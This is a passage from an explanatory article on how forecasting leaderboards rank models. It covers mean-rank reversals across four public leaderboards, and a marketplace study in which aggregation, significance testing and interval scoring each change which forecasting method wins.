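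The geometric mean ranks B first both before and after C is added. Each model's score depends only on its own errors and those of the seasonal naive forecast, so a new entry cannot change it. The order could reverse only if the tasks, the baseline or the models' own forecasts changed.

Sikder and Pillutla replayed the histories of four leaderboards and counted the pairs of top-ten entries that switched places even though neither entry's files had changed. They ranked the entries in every version by mean rank or win rate, even where the leaderboard displays a different score.

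| Leaderboard | Updates examined | Updates with a reversal | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval | 141 | 14 | 20 |
| fev-bench | 30 | 2 | 2 |
| Chronos Benchmark II | 11 | 3 | 8 |
| TIME | 44 | 12 | 13 |
| Total | 226 | 31 | 43 |

For example, GIFT-Eval added three entries on September 7, 2026. The mean ranks of limix_moe, CastStar and Falcon-Agent had been 20.59, 20.76 and 20.85. They became 22.24, 22.23 and 22.15, which reversed their order. On fev-bench, adding an unrelated model swapped second and third place. Geometric means produced no reversals on any of the four leaderboards.

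Mean ranks can also be manipulated. Sikder and Pillutla added a near-copy of each GIFT-Eval entry in turn, and in 42 of 128 cases this changed the order of the top ten. A developer could therefore change rivals' positions by submitting several versions of one model.

Geometric means are better for a public ranking because they cannot change in this way and readers can interpret them as relative errors, but a few datasets can dominate them. Sikder and Pillutla suggest publishing, next to each comparison, the largest share of the variance that comes from one source.

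### One marketplace, several winners

Combining series before calculating the errors can affect the ranking even more than the choice of average does. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, compared 24 methods on data from a marketplace for technical repair and installation work. They forecast monthly sales up to six months ahead for the whole market and for each of 1,887 business customers. The baseline was the company's own method, which takes sales in the same month of the previous year and adjusts them for recent growth.

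| | Market total | Individual customers |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline's rank | 2nd of 19 | 23rd of 25 |
| Methods significantly better than the baseline | 0 | 19 |
| Forecast errors in each Diebold–Mariano test | 126 | 66,068 |

The first column has fewer methods because some need many series and so cannot forecast a single total. With the same 19 methods and forecast origins in both columns, the baseline still ranked second for the total and 17th for individual customers.

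The two results differ because swings in individual customers' sales largely cancel in the total. In a typical month, the total moved by 7% of its average level, while the median customer's sales moved by 32%. Last year's pattern therefore predicts the smooth, seasonal total well, but not the sales of an irregular customer. When Islam and Mohammed split the customers into groups and forecast each group's total, the baseline ranked steadily lower as the groups became smaller.

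They averaged scaled errors arithmetically, which Davydenko and Fildes advise against. That averaging does not explain the result, because the baseline was also 22nd of 25 by both median error and mean rank.

The same reversal appeared in public data on 30,490 product series from ten Walmart stores. A similar baseline ranked first of seven methods for total sales and last for individual products. On Australian tourism data, where even the individual series are smooth and seasonal, the baseline again fell from first to last, but only one of the six other methods was significantly better. This fits the explanation, since aggregation has less smoothing to do when the series are already smooth.

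Each ranking in the marketplace study is correct for a different purpose. A finance department that budgets for total revenue can keep the simple baseline, while a sales team that plans for each customer should replace it. A leaderboard that averages over individual series gives only the ranking that the sales team needs.

Islam and Mohammed also argue that the number of errors determines whether the Diebold–Mariano test finds a difference, because a large enough sample makes even a tiny one significant. Their data support this only partly. When they averaged the differences across customers in each month, the test used just 25 values, and all 19 methods were still significantly better than the baseline. The large number of errors therefore cannot be the main reason the differences were significant.

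The test's result also depends on the form of the errors it uses. LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, had an average scaled error 17% lower than the baseline's, but it was significantly worse than the baseline in the test on pooled absolute errors.

The ranking changed again when Islam and Mohammed scored prediction intervals instead of point forecasts. They built each method's intervals from its own past errors and scored them on their width and on how often the outcome fell outside them. The rank correlation between point and interval accuracy was 0.39 overall and 0.02 for customers with infrequent orders. The method with the best point forecasts ranked 11th for intervals.

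This result is less certain than the one on aggregation. On the Walmart data, the correlation was 0.89, and adding five pretrained models did not change it. Islam and Mohammed could not explain the difference. The result is still a good reason for companies that use intervals to score them directly.

Since no method was best everywhere, the company's software chooses methods separately for each customer. It excludes those with too much bias or too few results, then averages the forecasts from the three with the lowest past errors. This achieved 55% of the improvement over the baseline that choosing the best single method with hindsight would have given. Using one strong method for every customer achieved 52% to 54%, so most of the benefit came from replacing the baseline, and choosing for each customer added only 1 to 3 percentage points.

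In their first analysis, Islam and Mohammed had found the opposite, that the selection rule was much worse than the baseline. They divided the rule's root mean squared error by the seasonal naive forecast's mean absolute error, but divided every other method's by the seasonal naive forecast's root mean squared error. A forecast's mean absolute error never exceeds its root mean squared error, so the smaller denominator inflated only the rule's scores.
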